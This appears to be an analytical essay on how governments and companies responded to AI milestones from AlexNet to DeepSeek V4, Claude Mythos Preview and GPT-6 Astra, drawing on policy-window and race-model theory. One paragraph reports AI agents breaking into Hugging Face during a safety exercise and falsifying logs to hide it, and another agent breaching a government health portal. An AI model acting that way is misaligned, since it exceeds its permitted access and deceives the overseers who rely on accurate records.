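The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks DeepSeek should have been a Sputnik moment. In a Marginal Revolution post, he writes that the United States answered Sputnik with investment and ambition, but met DeepSeek with "anxiety and retreat". In 2025 Trump proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, whose funding had tripled in the year after Sputnik, by 56%, and that of the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40%. Tabarrok also points to attacks on universities, high tariffs, and foreign scientists who were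 leaving or staying away.

The administration proposed the cuts for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek and would very likely have done so if R1 had never appeared. Still, the proposal shows how weak the alarm was, since a government that believed it was losing a scientific race would be unlikely to suggest such deep cuts to two of the main agencies that fund university research.

The best explanation for the difference, which Tabarrok himself mentions, is that large technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government does. In 1957 no company was going to launch a satellite for profit, but by 2025 several were competing to build the best AI, so officials could reasonably leave the race to them.

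Roberts argued in the RUSI article that DeepSeek was not a turning point. DeepSeek had bought its H800 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2023, so its success did not prove that the export controls had failed. Its founder named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. Western laboratories already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and could adopt the rest because DeepSeek had published them. They could also apply them with far more computing power. For Roberts, a real Sputnik moment would require China to overtake the United States, either by using AI throughout its economy or by finding a different route to advanced AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

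Roberts's technical judgement has held up fairly well. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the best American ones. But his definition is too strict, because Sputnik alarmed Americans even though their army had a rocket that could soon match it. He gives good reasons why officials did not need to panic, but those reasons don't explain why they didn't.

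A Project Syndicate commentary takes the opposite view, arguing that the danger in the race for AI justifies a public and private mobilisation "on the scale of the Manhattan Project" to keep democracies well ahead. Its author was not surprised that China had caught up, and blamed failures of Western policy and the AI industry's greed and short-sightedness.

American companies were already planning to spend more than the Manhattan Project did. The atomic bomb cost about $2 billion at the time, or some $30 billion in today's prices, and the planned spending on Stargate alone was more than ten times as much. A new Manhattan Project would therefore have had to add something other than money, such as government direction, secrecy or a single shared goal. No evidence has emerged that Washington attempted this because of DeepSeek. *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way*, a spring 2025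 column in The Irish Times, describes governments as panicking, but it lists many American programmes that followed Sputnik and none that followed R1.

### V4 and a calmer market

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 (Muller, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, 2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it can take in a million tokens of text at once and, at that length, needs only 27% as much computing per token as DeepSeek's previous model.

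V4 also ran on chips from Huawei, the Chinese company that Washington had spent years trying to hold back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said on a podcast that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek optimised its models for Huawei's hardware. Nvidia's shares did not fall this time, and the company closed at a market value of $5 trillion on the day of the launch, Business Today reports. Share prices in South Korea and Taiwan, which make much of the world's AI hardware, reached new highs the following Monday.

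Analysts quoted in Deccan Herald's *AI Model Release* said investors had grown used to cheap Chinese models. "The 'wow factor' was last year," said one. Investors had also seen chip sales nearly double since January 2025, so anyone who sold Nvidia that month for fear of falling demand had been wrong.

However, V4 was a weaker milestone than R1, so it is a poor test of whether people get used to such news. R1 had matched o1 in mathematics and science, while DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months. Other Chinese companies also had models about as good as V4-Pro. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) presented the official release on 13 August as an attempt to regain ground against domestic rivals. DeepSeek also raised its prices, in one case twelvefold at peak hours, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek launches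 V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). Such a steep rise was unlikely to renew fears that AI was about to become almost free.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is a better test because it came closer to the best American models. Taboga finds that the S&P 500 fell by 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 by 3.1% around its release, almost exactly as much as in January 2025. But chip shares were already falling and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again, so much of the decline may have been unrelated to K3. Nvidia fell by only 4.6%, while the heaviest losses were at the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax, which fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, so it threatened companies selling similar models more than it threatened chipmakers. Investors evidently still reacted to Chinese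 models, based on what each one implied for particular companies.

The American government said more around the release of V4 than it had around V3, but little of it was about the model. On 23 April, the day before the preview, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he promised to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. *State Dept Warns of Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek, Other China Firms* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that a State Department cable dated the next day named DeepSeek and told diplomats to raise the matter abroad. Officials must have prepared both the accusation and the cable before they could try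 V4, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. China called the charges groundless. DeepSeek has previously said that it did not intentionally train V3 on text generated by OpenAI's models.

If the accusations are true, the $5.6 million also excludes what American companies spent on the models DeepSeek copied. The accusations give officials a reason not to feel overtaken, too. A government that thinks its rival is copying will try to stop the copying before it pays for a larger programme of its own.

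Washington did only some of that. Officials considered putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). After Moonshot released K3 in July, a senior White House official accused the company of secretly copying Anthropic's most advanced model, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (AFP, 2026). In September, three American security agencies published a warning about six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and Beijing dismissed it as a smear, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

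## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, 2026: how rival states and firms responded

Most governments could not see what they could use GPT-3 for, but a model that can break into computer networks has a much more obvious use for a state. In 2026 two American companies had models with such abilities. In April the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest on the company's scale.

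China is the most important rival state, as the only country besides the United States at the front of AI development. That autumn it began formal talks with the United States on AI risks, but the talks are difficult to trace to either model.

### What a rival could learn

A long attack is hard for a model because it has to get many steps right. If one mistake ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish a 32-step attack in only 3% of its attempts (0.9^32), while one that succeeds 99% of the time would finish in 72%. This is only an illustration, since real attackers can retry a failed step. But it shows how a model that almost never finishes can be fairly close in per-step reliability to one that usually does, and why a rival might be surprised.

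The British test is stronger evidence than OpenAI's label because the institute did not build the model it tested. OpenAI was judging its own product, and a company may gain attention from a warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But the British test used a simulation, which can't fully show how a model would perform against a real network whose operators were watching for intruders.

Neither company published enough about its training for a rival to copy its model. The two models showed that such a system was feasible (p) but did much less to raise a rival's chance of catching up (s). A government could easily see the system's value (V), since spies and armed forces already break into networks. It could therefore have tried to build or obtain an equal model, strengthened its own networks, or tried to negotiate limits with the leader.

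### Attempts to match the models

OpenAI had been releasing better models for years and would have been planning another one in April even without Mythos Preview. Astra could still be mistaken for a response, because it came about five months later from one of Anthropic's closest competitors and OpenAI's main warning about it concerned the same field. Mythos Preview may have affected how OpenAI tested or released Astra, but the release date isn't evidence that it did. When leading companies already put most of their effort into the next model, they can change little that outsiders would notice in response to a competitor's success.

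It is also hard to tell whether Chinese companies were responding to Mythos Preview. DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April, too soon after Mythos Preview to have built it in reply. A White House official alleged that Moonshot copied Anthropic to build Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot was trying to keep up, but it may have wanted a better model for ordinary customers and had no particular interest in hacking.

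Chip purchases are a rough guide to how urgently China wants to catch up, because a government in a hurry to match Astra would normally want every good chip it could get. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

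The low orders could also mean that China was preparing for a longer contest. Buying Nvidia's chips would help Chinese developers now but leave them dependent on the United States, which can stop the supply. Building its own chips would lower China's s for the next few years and might raise it later. Bessent also had a reason to stress China's weakness, because he was defending the administration's policy on chip sales.

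On 16 November the US Commerce Department made it harder for China to catch up by restricting remote access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations could rent. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The rules are weak evidence of alarm about Mythos Preview or Astra. They extended a policy Washington had pursued since 2022 and came during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy, which had drawn attention to chip sales.

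### Defence without a race

Rivals can defend themselves against a hacking model without owning one. A bank or ministry that hears about Mythos Preview can repair its software and train its staff, and it has good reason not to announce which weaknesses it found. Such work is easier to overlook than a new supercomputer, so a government could take a milestone very seriously without starting anything that looks like a race.

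Britain's evaluation of Mythos Preview helped other governments judge the danger, but it was not a new programme. The institute that ran it would have tested a strong new model in April regardless of what the model could do.

Bessent saw defence differently, saying that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne, he did not say who was using them. A criminal in any country could use a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the remark isn't evidence that the Chinese state had built an answer to Mythos Preview. His argument shows how a government can describe staying ahead as self-protection, which makes defending hard to distinguish from racing.

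### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, almost two years before Mythos Preview. They resumed discussions in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

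President Xi was in Washington later that week. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's systems. China's State Council announced the same two measures the next day but used the term "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Apart from the name, the main difference is that the Americans promised another exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

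Neither government mentioned Mythos Preview, Astra or any incident in the quoted passages. Bessent came closest to giving an official explanation. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), he said before the summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs or using websites.

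In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions both cases and reports the view of Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country.

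Bessent's description fits these incidents better than it fits either model's test results. The connection is still an inference, because a government could discuss uncontrolled agents for reasons other than the Hugging Face attack. The timing doesn't settle the question, because The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks to Trump and Xi's May and September meetings together. Any part they agreed to in May would have come before the attack on Hugging Face but after the British test of Mythos Preview.

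The models and the incidents are also hard to separate as causes. Agents can break into a company only if the models behind them are good at hacking, so governments learned about capability as well as control from the attack. To officials who would never read an evaluation, a break-in at a real company was probably much more persuasive than a score, just as ChatGPT had been more persuasive than the GPT-3 paper. But the break-in suggested a different remedy, because a government that fears losing control of its own agents gains little from more powerful ones, whereas a warning from abroad could help it stop an attack or avoid blaming the wrong country.

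The September agreement was a small commitment. Arab48 reports that the White House did not say which agencies would run the channel or what kind of incident it was for. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought even these limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve.

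### What followed in November

Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would come closer to an agreed limit, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

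Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This would be the most substantial limit from the talks, but the evidence for it is thin. It does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on volny.centrum.cz.

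Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but the idea is older than Mythos Preview and Astra. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying. The two governments would also have to define a major operation and decide whether a commander could approve a whole campaign or had to approve each strike.

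UDN reports that the two governments set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, late in the promised month. It isn't clear whether they held the session that day or agreed on anything. The dialogue was most likely a response to a general worry about AI, which the two models contributed to and the summer's incidents made more urgent.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than people. Their paper appeared in October, after OpenAI had classified Astra as a Critical cyber risk. If they are right, even models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and Astra had not visibly started the race that many Americans assume is under way.

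They warn that such a race would be dangerous in three ways:

- The United States could lose it.
- It could lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might misjudge who was ahead, and a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first.
- Both sides could lose control of what they built, because developing very capable AI is faster and easier if nobody stops to make it safe.

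Rendall and colleagues' evidence about China is mostly the absence of signs that it is racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to win. Talk of a race comes mainly from Americans. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, and Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing for superintelligence.

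They suspect that some of these Americans are exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if Washington thinks regulation would make America lose to China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. But in November Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and asking researchers to leave the "default path". Companies can also profit from a real threat, so their motives don't show what China is doing.

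Rendall and colleagues also point out that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it loosened its controls to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. This weakens the idea that both sides are in an all-out contest, though the rules of 16 November, a few weeks later, support it.

The strongest case against them relies more on what China does than on what its leaders say. China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. It pays for laboratories that build large models and is developing its own chips, and its best companies have stayed within months of the American ones. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in second place and short of chips would also be foolish to announce a race, because the leader would probably tighten its export controls in response. Copying the leader's methods and spending on hardware would be a sensible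 way to race from behind, and it would look much like what China is doing now.

There is also some evidence of ambition. Patell and Guest, citing other researchers, note that some actors outside the United States are interested in AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. After AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as American state power, so they may well see Mythos Preview and Astra as American weapons, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI intended.

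Much of this behaviour fits an ordinary wish to catch up. A government can want better chatbots, factories and hacking tools without believing that superintelligence is possible. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. A Chinese official could want a model equal to Astra for intelligence work and still think a machine that surpasses humanity is too unlikely to fund. China is clearly trying to compete with the best American models, but the evidence that it is urgently pursuing something far beyond them is much weaker.

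A large secret programme can leave a visible gap in published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on fission had stopped appearing. Chinese AI companies have continued to publish, and DeepSeek released a technical report on V4 in April. A state crash programme that had taken over these companies would probably have stopped them from publishing, but a separate military programme could exist without affecting what they publish.

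Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to the present and warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race has begun. By contrast, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument assumes China would let itself fall hopelessly behind and Washington would use its lead to make AI safer. Trump's reluctance to risk the American lead by adding guardrails casts doubt on the second assumption.

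They would prefer joint research on safety, and would share safety methods with China even without a treaty, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is a small step towards such cooperation. He presented it as compatible with continued competition, which makes it easier for both governments to accept but does little to slow any race.

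### What outsiders cannot see

A Chinese laboratory may already have a model as good as Mythos Preview and not have announced it. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, longer than the roughly seven months between the British test and the Shenzhen summit. The reasons for secrecy are stronger with hacking, because a state that shows what its model can break into gives its targets a chance to fix the weakness, and a state that shows its defences helps attackers get around them.

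Outsiders also cannot tell how much intelligence agencies spend on such models, or whether Chinese agencies have managed to use Mythos Preview or Astra. An agency that already pays hackers could pay for computing out of the same budget. Outsiders know only slightly more about the dialogue. Most of what is known about the military understanding comes from one television interview with an American official, and either government may have good reason to keep any use of the incident channel secret too.

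The best public clues to a rival's response are likely to be chip purchases, new data centres, well-known researchers leaving public work and sudden gaps in what companies publish. Each has innocent explanations. For example, a very large data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite photograph doesn't show what its chips are training.

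## Which explanations fit all the cases

An explanation of why rivals respond to some AI milestones also has to explain why they don't respond to others. The last column of this table is a judgement of how well the evidence connects the responses to the milestone.

| Milestone | What rivals newly learned | Who could judge it | Companies' response | Governments' response | Delay | Evidence of cause |
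|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Networks that learn from examples beat hand-designed vision systems, on cheap hardware | Vision researchers | Bidding for its makers, then more purchases and hiring | None known | Within months | Strong for the bidding, weak for later deals |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | A program can beat the best Go players | Anyone who followed Go | More investment in Chinese start-ups | South Korean fund, Chinese military studies, perhaps China's 2017 plan | 2 days, 1 month, 16 months | Strong for the fund's timing and the studies, weak for the plan and the investment |
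| GPT-2, 2019 | Text models improve as they grow | Researchers, though anyone could read samples | Larger models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft | Talks and a hearing | 6 to 12 months | Moderate for Nvidia, weak for the rest |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The gains continue at 100 times the size | Researchers, then selected users | About a dozen similar models | Support for other people's models | 7 months in secret, about a year in public | Moderate |
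| ChatGPT, 2022 | Millions of people want a chatbot | Anyone with a web browser | Google's "code red" and merger, Chinese chatbots | Some funding, more regulation | 3 weeks for Google, 2 months or more for governments | Strong for companies, mixed for governments |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | A model close to the best can be cheap to train | Specialists | None known before R1 | None known before R1 | None to measure | None to weigh |
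| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A cheap model can reason almost as well as the best | Anyone with a phone | OpenAI's price cuts | Bans on government devices | Days | Strong for the bans, moderate for the prices |
| Mythos Preview and Astra, 2026 | AI can carry out long cyberattacks | Developers, official testers and selected companies | None that stands out from ordinary competition | US–China talks on AI risks | 5 months after Mythos Preview | Weak |

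### Public understanding and lost status

Perhaps rivals act when ministers and executives can judge a milestone without expert help. If so, AlphaGo, ChatGPT and R1 should have provoked strong responses, and results that first appeared in technical papers should not have. Governments' responses mostly fit this pattern. DeepSeek's two releases are the best evidence for it, because the same company published both within a month and only the one with a popular app caused alarm.

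*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.8 million Twitter posts about ChatGPT from its first two months. People with technical skills tended to post early and approve of ChatGPT, while people who write for a living tended to post later and were more sceptical. ChatGPT was easy to try, but the public could also use OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, which caused far less discussion. The paper attributes this difference partly to text being important in many more jobs. If that is right, people need to see what a system means for their own work, as well as be able to try it, before they discuss it widely.

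GPT-2 counts against this explanation, because its writing amazed people outside the field, yet no government responded by building a better model. AlexNet also counts against it, because only specialists understood the advance, yet companies were soon bidding for its makers. A large technology company employs specialists who can reach the people in charge of spending, so it can act on an advance the public doesn't understand. Even ChatGPT did not get a strong reaction from every government. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found that politicians in Sweden stayed relatively quiet while experts led the debate.

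If rivals respond to lost status, they should react when a known competitor has visibly beaten them. South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo and Google's to ChatGPT fit this well, but the American reaction to R1 does not. A Chinese company had publicly nearly matched the best American models, and Washington did little beyond restricting an app. One could argue that the United States had not really lost because its companies were still ahead, but that requires a stricter definition of losing than the one that explains the reaction to Sputnik.

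Rivalry can also motivate people when nothing new has happened. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu explains why he keeps improving systems that he expects to take over his speciality. If he slacked off, he writes, other companies would build the same models anyway, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one researcher, but his motive would have been much the same the month before. A constant motive can't explain why rivals responded to one milestone and not another.

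### Usefulness and the chance of catching up

A milestone with an obvious use or profit should provoke rivals who could benefit from it or would lose by going without it. This is the best single explanation of how companies reacted. It accounts for the bidding after AlexNet, the rush after ChatGPT, and Google's hesitation over GPT-3, which had no clear place in a search business.

Some evidence suggests that American officials also paid most attention to economic and military value. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, recorded the events mentioned in 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 96% of the mentions concerned games, technical advances, military rivalry, the adoption of AI or warnings from experts. The rest concerned protests, scandals and disasters. But one person classified all the mentions, and a document can mention an event that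 had no effect on spending.

AlphaGo fits this explanation poorly. A Go program has no practical use, but governments could see that the technology behind it did. Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with the explanation. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Chinese observers mostly took Anthropic's claims seriously. Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* said officials in Beijing saw models like it as possible offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access. The officials therefore recognised both the capability and its value, but the responses these people described were sanctions and blacklists, which Beijing was holding in reserve in case Washington acted against Chinese companies first.

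The strongest known government reaction to Mythos Preview came from the United States, Anthropic's home country. The Trump administration had promised little regulation, but ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes it as creating a de facto licensing system for the most advanced models. The administration had no rival to catch and acted because it saw a danger. An obvious military use can therefore lead a government to control a technology, whether or not it leads a rival to build its own version.

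Another possibility is that rivals respond only if they think they can catch up. That would explain why AlexNet and GPT-2 had so many imitators, and why no university built a GPT-3 alone. It also fits the behaviour of Chinese companies in 2026. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic. ChinaTalk reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, promised in June that China would match Mythos by the end of the year.

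Most rivals seem to need a good chance of success before they spend heavily, but a good chance doesn't make them want to spend. Google's response to GPT-3 is the main evidence that it doesn't. Google had the computers, money and staff to match GPT-3, but took about 18 months to surpass it.

### Waiting plans and competing emergencies

Governments can act quickly when somebody already has a plan and needs only an occasion to carry it out, and most of the fast responses had such a plan behind them. South Korean companies were already setting up a research centre when their president announced the AlphaGo fund. When ChatGPT appeared, an official review was already considering Britain's computing needs, and Google had a conversational model it had not released.

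Having a plan ready explains how fast a government responds and what it does better than it explains whether the government responds at all. When GPT-3 was new, the National Security Commission on AI was pressing Congress for far more research money, and the year before R1, another congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Neither commission got what it asked for, and neither milestone set off a large American programme.

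The last possible explanation is that governments ignore a milestone when they have something more urgent to deal with. This fits GPT-3, which appeared during the first months of the pandemic, but not GPT-2, because no comparable emergency was under way in February 2019. ChatGPT arrived during the war in Ukraine and a surge in prices, and governments still responded to it. The explanation is also very hard to disprove, since a government always has some other problem that could explain why it did nothing.

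None of the six explanations fits all the cases alone. For companies, the best explanation is a visible effect on the business, provided someone inside the company understands the result. Governments responded most clearly when officials could judge the milestone themselves, saw something of their own at risk, and had a manageable step ready. This combination explains South Korea's fund and the bans on DeepSeek's app, but not the American chip controls of October 2022, which were at least as urgent as either and followed no known milestone.

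### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have long asked why some disasters lead to new laws while others soon fade from politics. In a 1984 book, John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly separately. In the first, problems compete for attention. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, pressure groups and the public mood. Change becomes possible when the streams come together during a brief "window of opportunity".

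Kingdon wrote that people with a favoured solution "lie in wait in and around government" for a suitable problem (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Stewart McClure, a Senate clerk, did almost exactly this when he suggested selling an education bill as a defence measure after Sputnik. Solutions have to exist in advance because attention moves on quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many policy windows open but most close before anyone can use them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are technically workable and easy to put into practice. Banning DeepSeek from government phones met that standard far better than building a rival would have.

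A focusing event is a sudden event that pushes a problem up the agenda. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote Thomas Birkland's stricter definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause or reveal possible harm to a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time.

The timing condition separates the AI milestones surprisingly well. Officials and the public learned of Lee Sedol's loss at the same time, and they could try ChatGPT in the same week. Specialists read about GPT-3 seven weeks before it became widely popular, and about V3 a month before investors sold their shares. Ministers are under less pressure when they hear of something only through advisers than when their voters are already talking about it.

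Other parts of the theory fit less well. In *After Disaster*, Birkland developed it from studies of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An oil spill does visible damage and suggests remedies such as safer tankers. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A clever program may harm nobody for years, and people can disagree about whether to build a better one, regulate it or do nothing. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings get a lot of attention but seldom change American law, because the two sides disagree about what the problem is.

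After ChatGPT, people who wanted control won much of that contest. China's internet regulator already had rules for deepfakes and quickly wrote more for chatbots. Chinese companies were hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in a ChinaTalk discussion that they held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the approvals. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach to governing AI because of a perceived threat to humanity. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT also helped to concentrate more power in large companies.

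The theory is a weak forecasting tool. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can be sure beforehand which ones will have much effect. DeLeo and colleagues also report that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that it usually takes repeated experience of the same problem to do so. If so, part of the response to ChatGPT may have been a delayed response to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which a test that treats each milestone as a separate case will miss.

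### When knowing the gap calms a race

Learning that a rival is ahead could make a state try harder or give up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine a related choice with a mathematical model. Two states compete to build a powerful but dangerous military technology. Each has a fixed capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. What remains is its performance, and its chance of winning depends on its lead in performance over the other:

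chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead wins. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

The solution is simplest when the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability:

leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

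Enmity runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins, even safely. The leader wins in this version, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety. With enmity at 0.9, the results are:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

Learning how capable a rival is eases the race if the gap proves wide and intensifies it if the gap proves narrow. When the gap is narrow, the trailing state could win by skipping a little safety, so the leader has to skip some too. The leader can be careful when the gap is wide, because the trailing state could win only by being so reckless that it would be better off losing.

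Which effect matters more depends on decisiveness (m). In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy if m is above about 6, and safer below that. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which applies the same model to AI, notes that this limits an earlier finding by Stuart Armstrong and others that open knowledge was more dangerous.

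These results depend on strong assumptions. There are only two states, one of them wins everything, and a disaster hurts both equally. When capabilities are public, each side knows them exactly. The most important assumption for AI milestones is that capability is fixed at the start. A state in the model can cut safety to go faster, but it can't respond by building more computers or hiring more researchers. The model therefore predicts how carefully rivals will race, but is little help in predicting whether they will start a crash programme.

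Google's behaviour after ChatGPT is close to what the model describes. Google had kept technology of similar quality from the public out of caution, then released it within months. The gap can't be the whole explanation, because Google had not been far behind after GPT-3 either. Google stood to lose more after ChatGPT than after GPT-3, which corresponds to higher enmity in the model. At a gap of 0.45, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the leader's safety from 0.9 to 0.5. ChatGPT could have had this effect without changing anyone's estimate of who was ahead.

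Emery-Xu and colleagues also match the model to four historical cases. In the space race, the gap was small and publicly known, and both sides hurried. Most states that could build nuclear weapons have stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where everyone can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. In the 1950s the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it privately believed it was far behind. One example for each combination is a weak test, and most of the cases have other good explanations. For instance, many countries without nuclear weapons have a powerful ally that promises to defend them.

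### Racing on false information

The American missile build-up was based on a mistaken belief about Soviet missile numbers. In October 1957, the month Sputnik was launched, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Better intelligence in 1961 showed that it had four, while the United States had about 40.

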